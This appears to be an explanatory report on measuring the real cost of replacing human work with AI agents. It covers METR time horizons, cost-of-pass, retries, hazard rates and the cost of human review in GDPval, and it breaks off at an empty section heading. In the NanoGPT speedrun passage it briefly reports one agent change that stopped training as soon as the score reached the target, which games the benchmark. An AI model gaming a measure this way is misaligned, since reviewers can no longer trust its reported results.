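# Cost per success and the real cost of replacing human work with AI agents

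## What a cost-per-success comparison measures

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to work through a job in many steps, such as writing code, running it, reading the error and trying again. Developers charge for the underlying model by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so every run of an agent has a price. To judge whether agents will replace human workers, people often take the cost of a run, adjust it in some way for how often runs succeed, and compare the result with what a person would charge for the same task. The agent's cost usually comes out at a few percent of the human's pay.

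METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an early figure of this kind in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than 10% of what a human expert would cost on the same task. They assumed the expert was paid $143.61 an hour, the average annual salary of a Google engineer at level L4 (about $287,000) divided by 2,000 working hours. The agents in that paper are long out of date. A 2026 analysis of METR's data puts the ratio near 3% for newer models, although the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising.

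Kwa and colleagues present their figure in a passage on future work, as a sign that developers could use much more computing on each task and still spend less than a human expert would cost. They do not offer it as an estimate of what replacing the expert would cost.

### Time horizon

Both percentages rest on METR's main measure of ability, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times on each one, and fitted a curve to the results:

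```
probability of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) )
```

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. At 80% reliability, horizons were four to six times shorter.

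METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that no model met the standard on work that calls for judgment.

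The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

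Human time also matters for cost comparisons, because multiplying it by a wage gives the human's price. METR timed only the people who succeeded, so the human price omits failures, just as the agent's does. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, though this is not an ordinary failure rate at work, since METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in reasonable time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28–47% and changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The usual comparison is therefore probably unfair to the agent on this point.

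### Four measures of cost

The cost per attempt is what one run of the agent costs in model fees and computing, whether or not it succeeds. Four different figures are based on it, and writers on automation do not always distinguish between them.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of successful runs | The average cost of only those runs that succeeded | Every failed run |
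| Cost per success | Cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed | The work of finding out which attempts succeeded, and any harm from those that did not |
| Cost per accepted job | Spending on attempts and checks, divided by the number of results accepted as good, rightly or wrongly | Specification, supervision, repairs after delivery, and errors that slip past the check |
| Full cost of delegation | Everything spent to get usable work from someone or something else: specification, attempts, checking, rework, supervision and escaped defects | No cost, in principle, though several of the parts are hard to measure |

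An escaped defect is an error that the check misses and that is found, or does harm, after the work is in use. Rework is the effort of repairing or redoing delivered work that was not good enough.

METR's 2025 figure and the 3% are both based only on the cost of successful runs. This matters most near an agent's 50% horizon, where about half the runs fail and the money spent on them is left out.

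A buyer can lower the cost per accepted job by checking less. The cost is lowest when the buyer accepts every result unread, but the buyer then also accepts every defect the agent produced.

Kwa and colleagues saw that something was missing. They had also tried agents on a handful of real problems in METR's own code, and they noted there that an agent competes only if its total cost is below what the code's regular maintainer would cost. They planned a measure that would combine model fees, success rate and the effort of scoring the result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a theoretical paper from March 2026, writes two of the missing parts as separate terms. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a checking cost that depends on how much effort the worker puts into the check, and a correction cost equal to

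```
d × (1 − p) × φ(s) × C
```

where d is the extent to which the worker delegates, p the AI's chance of being right, φ(s) the chance that checking effort s catches an error, and C what it costs the worker to do the task. In this model a failure that somebody catches costs a whole human job. In the cost-per-success calculation it costs one more run of the agent.

### The cost-of-pass framework

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) formalizes cost per success. It defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt gives the correct answer. If attempts are independent, a first success takes 1/R attempts on average, each with an expected cost of C. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass.

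The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the cost of the cheapest option among all available models and a human expert. Including the expert keeps the frontier finite when no model succeeds, because the expert can still solve the problem.

Erol and colleagues estimated the cost of human work, without hiring anyone, by multiplying a plausible time by a plausible hourly rate. They used the top of each range and assumed that a qualified expert is nearly always right. For AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, they took the time from the contest rules (15 problems in three hours, or 12 minutes each) and the rate from private tutors, who charge $45–$100 an hour, which gives up to $20 a problem. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they used the $100 an hour that experts earned for writing and validating questions, but the 35 minutes that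 skilled people from outside the field took with access to the web. The resulting $58 therefore combines one group's pay with another group's time. When they substituted Indian pay rates, the estimate for an AIME problem fell to at most $4.55. The main pattern held, but the results shifted slightly towards cheap, less accurate models, because a failure costs less when the human fallback is cheap.

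The group tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with eight runs on each problem. The frontier cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME.

One of their results shows how much the cost per success depends on whether cost is divided by success rate before or after averaging across problems. OpenAI's o3-mini cost about two cents per attempt on AIME and was right 77% of the time. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate gives less than three cents per success, against $20 for the human. But the frontier for o3-mini together with the human is $2.03 per problem. Nearly all of that must be the cost of the human. The figure fits a case in which three of the contest's thirty problems go to the expert at $20 each and the model handles the rest for a few cents each. The two calculations use the same runs, but their results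 differ by a factor of more than fifty.

Similarly, on 16 customer-service tasks with a human price of $2.06 each, the frontier over all the models and the human was $0.73. That is a real saving, but the remaining cost is over a third of the human price, far above 3%.

### What the division assumes

For C/R to be the price of usable work, three things have to be true.

The comparison assumes that the buyer can recognise failures at no cost, because someone who pays for attempts until one succeeds has to know when to stop. Erol and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small model that they told to pick answers at random. On GPQA-Diamond its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best of the real models with a human as fallback. Its cost was so low because a quarter of random guesses on a four-option question are correct and guesses are almost free. But only someone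 who already knows the answers could pick out the correct guesses, and that person wouldn't need the model.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents add fully valid economic capacity only where somebody can verify their output. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task much more than the cost of verifying one. Slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verification. Some cost comparisons include a reviewer's time, such as the one in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work.

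The comparison also holds only if failures do no harm. On a benchmark, a wrong answer wastes only the tokens used to produce it. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made the human timings more expensive to collect. As an example of a harmful failure, Erol and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that books the wrong flight. Their framework can include a penalty for such errors and the cost of checking, but their published results include neither.

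The last assumption is that attempts are independent, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance of success on the next one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer gains nothing by retrying a task from the group that always failed. Agents can also fail repeatedly at tasks that people find easy. One job in METR's own code was to write simple comments across ten files. It took the maintainers less than five minutes, and the agents of early 2025 failed at it in all 30 runs.

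### Substitutability

Substitutability is how far a buyer can replace human hours with agent work at the same quality without paying more in total. It depends on the buyer's entire workload and bill, while a price per success covers only the attempts that worked. Substitutability can therefore be almost anything, including very low, even when the price per success is very low.

The result of a cost-per-success comparison depends partly on which human the agent is compared with. METR's timings come mostly from contractors who were new to the task's context, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer five. An agent that did this fix for 10% of the contractor's pay would cost as much as about eight minutes of the contractor's work, so a maintainer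 at the same hourly rate would be cheaper. METR's tasks also leave out, by design, a good deal of what jobs involve, such as dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can score.

An agent with a low cost per success may not be able to do a large amount of work at that cost. METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement on an optimization problem. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and the human is the better buy above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain in speed. The agents of July 2026 had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running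 it again adds little once it has found them. The estimate is rough, and newer models may well do better, but as long as agents have such a limit, beating a human on a $1,000 budget doesn't show that they would do so on a $100,000 one.

Even when a substitute does the work properly, the effort of delegating to it can cancel out the saving. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests this with an expensive frontier model that delegates coding to small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one pilot, the small model's code passed its tests and went into use, but that did not establish a saving, because the frontier model also spends tokens on specifying the task, reviewing the result and recovering from failures. In another set of tasks, delegating to a model called Nemotron required about 8.6 times as much frontier-model spending per verified success as having the frontier model do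 the work directly. A person who delegates also has to specify the task, review the result and deal with failures, and the wages for that time are part of the cost.

### A running example

An invented job shows how much each missing cost matters. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't describe any particular occupation or model.

- A human does the job for $100.
- An agent attempt costs $3 and is sound half the time.
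- A human check of one result costs $20. It catches 90% of bad work and never rejects good work.
- An escaped defect costs $500.
- Specifying and supervising a job costs $15.

Later sections begin with the agent's price per success alone and add one cost at a time.

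## Failed attempts and the cost of trying again

Suppose an attempt at a job costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the buyer keeps paying for attempts until one succeeds. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The buyer always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer is back at the start with N attempts still to expect. So

```
N = 1 + (1 − p) × N,   which gives   N = 1/p
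cost per success = c × N = c/p
```

In the running example, an attempt costs $3 and succeeds half the time, so a success takes two attempts on average and costs $3/0.5 = $6, or 6% of the human's $100. About one job in 32 will fail five times in a row, but those five attempts cost only $15.

Failed runs may cost more or less than successful ones. If a successful run costs s and a failed run costs f, the same reasoning gives

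```
cost per success = s + f × (1 − p)/p
```

At a success rate of p = 0.5, an agent fails once for each success on average. If it spends heavily on jobs it can't do, its cost per success may therefore be far higher than the cost of a successful run.

### Failures that repeat

The formula applies only when attempts are independent. When an agent lacks an ability that a job requires, every retry fails, and a success rate averaged over many jobs does not show this.

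Suppose a buyer tries the agent up to five times on each job, pays the human $100 if they all fail, and can recognize a failure at no cost. The three workloads below all have an average success rate of 50%, so dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives $6 for each.

| Workload | Agent runs, per job | Human fallback, per job | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every job has a 50% chance on each attempt | $5.81 | $3.13 | $8.94 |
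| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third have a 50% chance | $7.94 | $34.38 | $42.31 |
| Half always succeed, half never do | $9.00 | $50.00 | $59.00 |

The agent's own bill barely changes. Almost all of the difference comes from the jobs that end up with the human.

In METR's data, an agent that attempts the same task several times usually gets the same result each time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. This is probably because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. Runs launched together could also share technical faults, but Zhao found no clear difference between pairs of runs from the same batch and pairs from different batches. The test was too weak to rule out a modest difference.

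The running example assumes that every job has the same chance of success on every attempt. This assumption favors the agent and keeps its cost per success at $6.

### Diminishing returns to more spending

A buyer can also spend more on each job in the hope of a better result. Erol and colleagues tested two common methods with models from 2024 and early 2025: majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers from the model, and self-refinement, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer. The gains in accuracy were usually too small to justify the extra cost.

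METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement, measures diminishing returns over much larger sums. For its July 2026 test on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 24 hours each and had together cut training time by 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every contribution, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The two methods suggested roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

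The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. The $2,500 therefore includes failed human attempts, which METR's task timings leave out. It omits what the contributors paid for computing, which they described as modest.

METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to speed up a March 2026 version of the code, which already trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 high-end graphics processors and run as many experiments as its budget allowed. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran the claimed improvements, and the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

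The best two agents, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real speedups of about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's rate, the same speedups would have cost about $3,750 and $2,500 in human labor. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the shared code. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the score first reached the target. Counting only the acceptable changes, the agents' work would have cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labor.

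These dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If 1% of speedup costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The agents also spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR expects that a less wasteful setup would lower the cost without raising the maximum speedup much. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the dollar figures are probably out of date. Newer models' curves may still flatten, but METR expects that agents' returns will eventually diminish no faster than people's, and an expenditure horizon will then no longer exist.

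### Longer tasks

So far p has been a fixed number, but it falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how it falls. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this a constant hazard rate. It gives

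```
p = 2^(−t/h)
```

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. One rationale for the rule is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing at any link ruins the whole. The rule also puts a price on reliability: an agent can handle tasks only a seventh as long as its half-life at 90% reliability, and a seventieth as long at 99%.

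If an attempt costs a dollars per hour of human working time, and the human charges w dollars an hour, then

```
agent's cost per success = a × t × 2^(t/h)
human's cost             = w × t
break-even length        = h × log2(w/a)
```

The human's cost grows in proportion to the job's length, while the agent's cost per success grows exponentially. Suppose the $100 job in the running example is exactly one half-life long and the price of an attempt also grows in proportion to length.

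| Length in half-lives | Chance of success | One attempt | Cost per success | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $3 | $6 | $100 |
| 2 | 25% | $6 | $24 | $200 |
| 4 | 6.3% | $12 | $192 | $400 |
| 5 | 3.1% | $15 | $480 | $500 |
| 6 | 1.6% | $18 | $1,152 | $600 |

Even if checking is free, an agent whose attempts cost 3% of the human price costs more per success than a human on tasks longer than about five times its half-life. Halving the price of an attempt raises the break-even task length by only one half-life, while doubling the half-life doubles it.

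A back-of-the-envelope model from February 2026 did this calculation with more realistic prices. It assumed an agent that takes 80 steps for each hour of human work at 22 cents a step, a half-life of five hours, and a human who costs $150 an hour. With a constant hazard and no charge for checking, the agent and the human cost the same on a task of about 16 hours. A 40-hour task takes 256 attempts on average and costs about $180,000, against $6,000 for the human. Five hours is far too short for today's best agents. With a half-life of 40 hours, which is about what recent models manage, the break-even point rises to roughly three weeks of work.

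### Is the hazard rate constant?

Ord fitted the rule to METR's 2025 data and found that it matched about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. On another set of problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that an exponential curve and a METR-style curve ranked models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. But a constant hazard implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Real success rates seem to fall earlier than the rule predicts, and then more slowly.

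Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows for this, the Weibull curve, which can take the form

```
p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)
```

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

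Ord also suggested Hamilton's analysis to the February model's creator, who then revised the model. With κ at 0.7, the break-even point moves from 16 hours to about 24. A 40-hour task takes about 20 attempts and costs $13,744, which is still more than twice the human price but far less than thirty times. Short tasks come out slightly worse, with the success rate on a one-hour task falling from 87% to 80%. In the revised model, human review costs more than computing at plausible settings.

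Relying on this gentler curve is a problem because Zhao proved that METR-style curves can't show that the hazard declines within a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard can appear to decline even when each task's hazard is constant or rising, because the hard tasks fail early and the easy ones remain. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five best models in METR's older data, Zhao found evidence against a falling hazard. In the newer data, that result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

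An average success rate can understate how many attempts a buyer will need. Suppose two tasks are equally long, but the agent has a 50% chance of success on one and a 1% chance on the other. The first takes two attempts on average and the second takes 100, for a mean of 51. Their average success rate of 25.5% would suggest only about four. Likewise, the revised model's estimate of 20 attempts for a 40-hour task holds only if every such task has the same 5% chance of success. If the agent can do one in twenty of them reliably and the rest not at all, most of the retries are wasted. The revised model therefore probably understates the cost of long tasks for a buyer who needs all of them done.

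### Splitting a task into checked pieces

The obvious way around exponential growth is to divide the work. With a constant hazard, a task of length t split into n equal pieces, each of which the buyer checks and retries separately, costs

```
a × t × 2^(t/(n × h))
```

The job of six half-lives cost $1,152 as a whole. As six pieces of one half-life each, it costs 6 × $6 = $36.

All of this gain comes from the checks. If nobody checks the pieces until the end, the job succeeds only if all six do, which has a 1.6% chance, the same as for the undivided job. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, splitting without checks lowers the chance of success, because each new piece starts again in the risky early phase. With κ at 0.7, the undivided job would succeed 8.8% of the time, and the unchecked pieces would all succeed 1.6% of the time.

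Somebody also has to define the pieces and fit them together, and some work doesn't divide into parts that anyone can judge separately. The original February model included the cost of splitting. In that model, pieces of three to six hours worked best for a 24-hour task and cut the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human's to between one and two times, which is still no cheaper than the human.

Software that is easy to test may be the best case for splitting. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) put the 50% horizon on such tasks between a month and several years as of March 2026. The estimate is tentative, and it allows the agent a budget of roughly what a human would cost for the same work, so it doesn't show that agents can do the work for a few percent of the human cost. Redwood's estimate of the horizon at 90% reliability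 was much shorter. One commenter suggested that these tasks are shorter than they look, since a huge team of people who each knew little about the project could probably do many of them too.

### The dispute over running costs

The calculations above take the price of an attempt as given. Whether that price is rising relative to human pay is disputed.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what agents cost per hour of human work. The estimates use a METR chart of how several models' time horizons grow and then level off as they spend more on each task. At the cheapest point on each curve, an hour of horizon cost from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the flat part of the curves, where METR takes its headline horizons. There, an hour cost about $13 for Grok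 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

Ord noted that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models using those of o1, an expensive model, so the curves might overstate their costs several times over. The upward trend depends heavily on these models.

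A more basic objection, from the 2026 analysis behind the 3% figure, is that the costs on METR's chart are caps on what an agent may spend on any one task, and most runs finish well below the cap. METR fits the horizon to tasks of all lengths, so a higher cap can raise the horizon by letting the agent finish a few very long, expensive tasks. Ord's method then divides a budget big enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of, say, 1.6 hours. When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach that range. Across models, the analysis finds that Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64.

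This objection seems right. A spending cap is not the amount spent, and Ord's figures for the flat part of the curves don't describe what anyone would pay for a typical task of that length. But the 3% is a median over successful runs only, at a task length where about half the runs fail. The cost per success is about 6% of the human price if a failure costs as much as a success, and about 12% if a failure costs three times as much.

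As a check, the analysis adds the failed runs back in. The median rises for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, and barely changes for most other models. This is reassuring about the trend, but the median still isn't a cost per success, because it isn't divided by the success rate and doesn't reflect how expensive the worst runs are. A buyer pays for every run, so the mean matters more than the median.

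Another of its tests is more reliable. It measures how long a task can be before an agent's chance of finishing it within a fixed share of the human cost drops to 50%, and this test counts failures against the agent. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, this task length, or affordable horizon, doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no limit. Rising spending therefore can't explain most of the recent growth in horizons on METR's tasks.

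The conclusion that companies can profitably automate work at these horizons needs more support, because it assumes that they cap their spending, retry the failures they have identified, and stop there. A scoring program identifies failures on METR's tasks for free. An employer would have to pay to identify them, and would still have to deal with the tasks on which the agent fails every time.

A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether spending doubles faster than horizons do. The available data are inconclusive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of running the leading models on standard benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year, which is in the middle of that range. The comparison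 is also loose because the benchmarks contain the same questions each year, so longer tasks can't explain the rising cost. About half of the measured progress on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on software and contest mathematics.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord pointed out that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show costs rising rapidly. That is a good reason to publish costs alongside time horizons, but METR's data so far don't show agents getting more expensive relative to people.

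### Falling prices

The price of the best model is a poor guide to what the same abilities will cost a year later. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI replies to another of Ord's essays, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% right in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

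Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Prices fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of a score in the top range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for a score in the lowest range. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them and seem to fail more easily on other tasks.

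A tenfold price cut would move the break-even point in the half-life table from about five half-lives to a little over eight. It would matter much less for the job in the running example, where the cost per success would fall from $6 to 60 cents. That would save $5.40 on work a human does for $100, and the buyer would still have to find out which attempts succeeded.

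## The cost of human checking

Most professional work has no scoring program like the ones METR uses, so somebody has to read the result and decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI's researchers recorded how long this takes when they built GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, and used that time to estimate how much an expert would save by using a model.

### GDPval's cost analysis

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled AI and human deliverables for each task.

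The cost analysis uses averages over 220 tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing an AI deliverable takes 109 minutes and costs $86. A GPT-5 attempt takes about four and a half minutes and costs about 76 cents, 1/474 of what the expert costs. GPT-5's win rate against the human deliverable is 39%.

Dividing 76 cents by 39% gives a cost per success of $1.95, which is about 185 times cheaper than the expert. That division isn't in the paper, which goes straight on to add the reviewer. Let M be the cost of an attempt, V the cost of a review, H the cost of the expert doing the task and w the win rate. The paper considers an expert who reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it falls short, and an expert who allows the model up to n attempts before taking over:

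```
one try, then redo         = M + V + (1 − w) × H
up to n tries, then redo   = (M + V) × (1 − (1 − w)^n)/w + (1 − w)^n × H
tries without limit        = (M + V)/w
```

With one try, GPT-5 costs $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307 per task, 15% less than the $361 for an expert working alone. With unlimited tries, the cost is about $222. The table divides the expert's cost by the cost with each model, so 2 means half the expert's cost and anything below 1 means the expert working alone is cheaper. The "per success" column multiplies the paper's per-attempt ratio by the win rate.

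| Model | Win rate | Per attempt | Per success | One reviewed try | Repeated reviewed tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 647 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 368 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 169 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 185 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Cost per success ranks these models in almost the reverse order of their cost with human review included. GPT-4o has the lowest cost per success of the four, 647 times cheaper than the expert, but reviewing its drafts until one is good enough would cost nearly twice as much as the expert. A good draft takes eight reviews on average with GPT-4o and between two and three with GPT-5.

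The formulas also show that another reviewed attempt is worth buying only if M + V is less than w × H, which here means a win rate above 24%. The model's price hardly affects this break-even rate because nearly all of M + V is the reviewer's pay. Wages also have little effect, as long as the reviewer and the expert earn similar amounts. According to the paper, median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost, but raising both wages by the same factor would leave the last two columns almost unchanged.

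### Is the estimate too harsh on the model?

Several of the paper's assumptions count against GPT-5, but the published 39% win rate may be more generous than the paper's definition of a win. Under that definition, graders must rate a deliverable better than the expert's, so a tie would count as a failure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 35.5% clear wins and 38.8% wins or ties for GPT-5, which suggests that the 39% already includes ties. Counting only clear wins would lower the two savings ratios from 1.18 and 1.63 to 1.13 and 1.48.

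A more important assumption is that the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, when many of these drafts were usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version, disagreeing with the original grader. If a buyer could use every draft not rated bad or catastrophic, about 82% of GPT-5's output would be usable, and the expert would cost 2.4 times as much as one reviewed try. But that buyer would often be accepting worse work than the expert would have produced.

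The paper also says that its formula for repeated tries understates the benefit of using the model, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and review the next draft faster. But the formula also errs in the other direction by giving every new attempt the same 39% chance of success, whereas agents in METR's data tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. If that is also true of office work, the ratio for one try is a better guide than the ratio for many.

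The analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which the paper notes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Raters classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, or just under 2% of all its drafts. This omission wouldn't matter if reviewers caught every such mistake, as the formulas assume, but expert graders agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. The analysis also omits the cost of reviewing the human's own work, though employers often review it.

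The 109 minutes is only a stand-in for review time. It comes from experts who were grading a task for the first time and had at least two deliverables to rank. Someone who had set the task and was reading a single draft might be quicker, but they wouldn't have a finished human version to compare it with, and having one must make some errors easier to see.

### Newer models and the review ceiling

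Win rates have risen a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives win-or-tie rates for several models from the spring of 2026. The savings in the next table are this report's calculations, not OpenAI's. They use the newer rates in the 2025 formulas, with the old $86 review cost and GPT-5's cost of 76 cents per attempt.

| Model | Wins or ties | One reviewed try | Repeated reviewed tries |
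| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| A perfect model that costs nothing | 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The newer models' prices hardly affect the savings ratios. OpenAI put GPT-5.2's cost at under 1% of the expert's, and even a full 1% would lower the ratios by only about 0.1. The ratios depend more on whether ties count as successes. GPT-5.2 Thinking won outright in 49.8% of comparisons, and if only those wins count, its savings ratios are only 1.3 and 2.1. OpenAI didn't publish separate win and tie rates for GPT-5.5.

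GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, but OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. A higher score couldn't lower the cost of a finished task much. With GPT-5.5 and repeated tries, that cost is about $102, and $86 of it would remain even if the model were perfect and free.

The same limit applies to speed. If an expert reviews every output, the work takes at least as long as the review, so

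```
speedup ≤ time to do the task / time to review it = 404/109 = 3.7
```

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. With GPT-5's four and a half minutes included, the limit is 3.56. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but Lijo notes that this figure covers only the model's time. In the workflow with one reviewed try, GPT-5's speedup is between 1.12, if the expert redoes every losing draft in full, and 3.56, if no draft needs repair.

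Better models may be slower. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times faster than the experts, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. At exactly 11 times, a draft takes 37 minutes and the maximum speedup falls to 2.8 times, though the expert can do something else while waiting.

A ceiling of about four is far below the savings that a cost-per-success comparison suggests. The ceiling depends on how long the review takes. If a reviewer spends only 20 minutes on each draft, the ceiling rises to about 20, but the reviewer will miss more errors.

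### How much checking is worth doing

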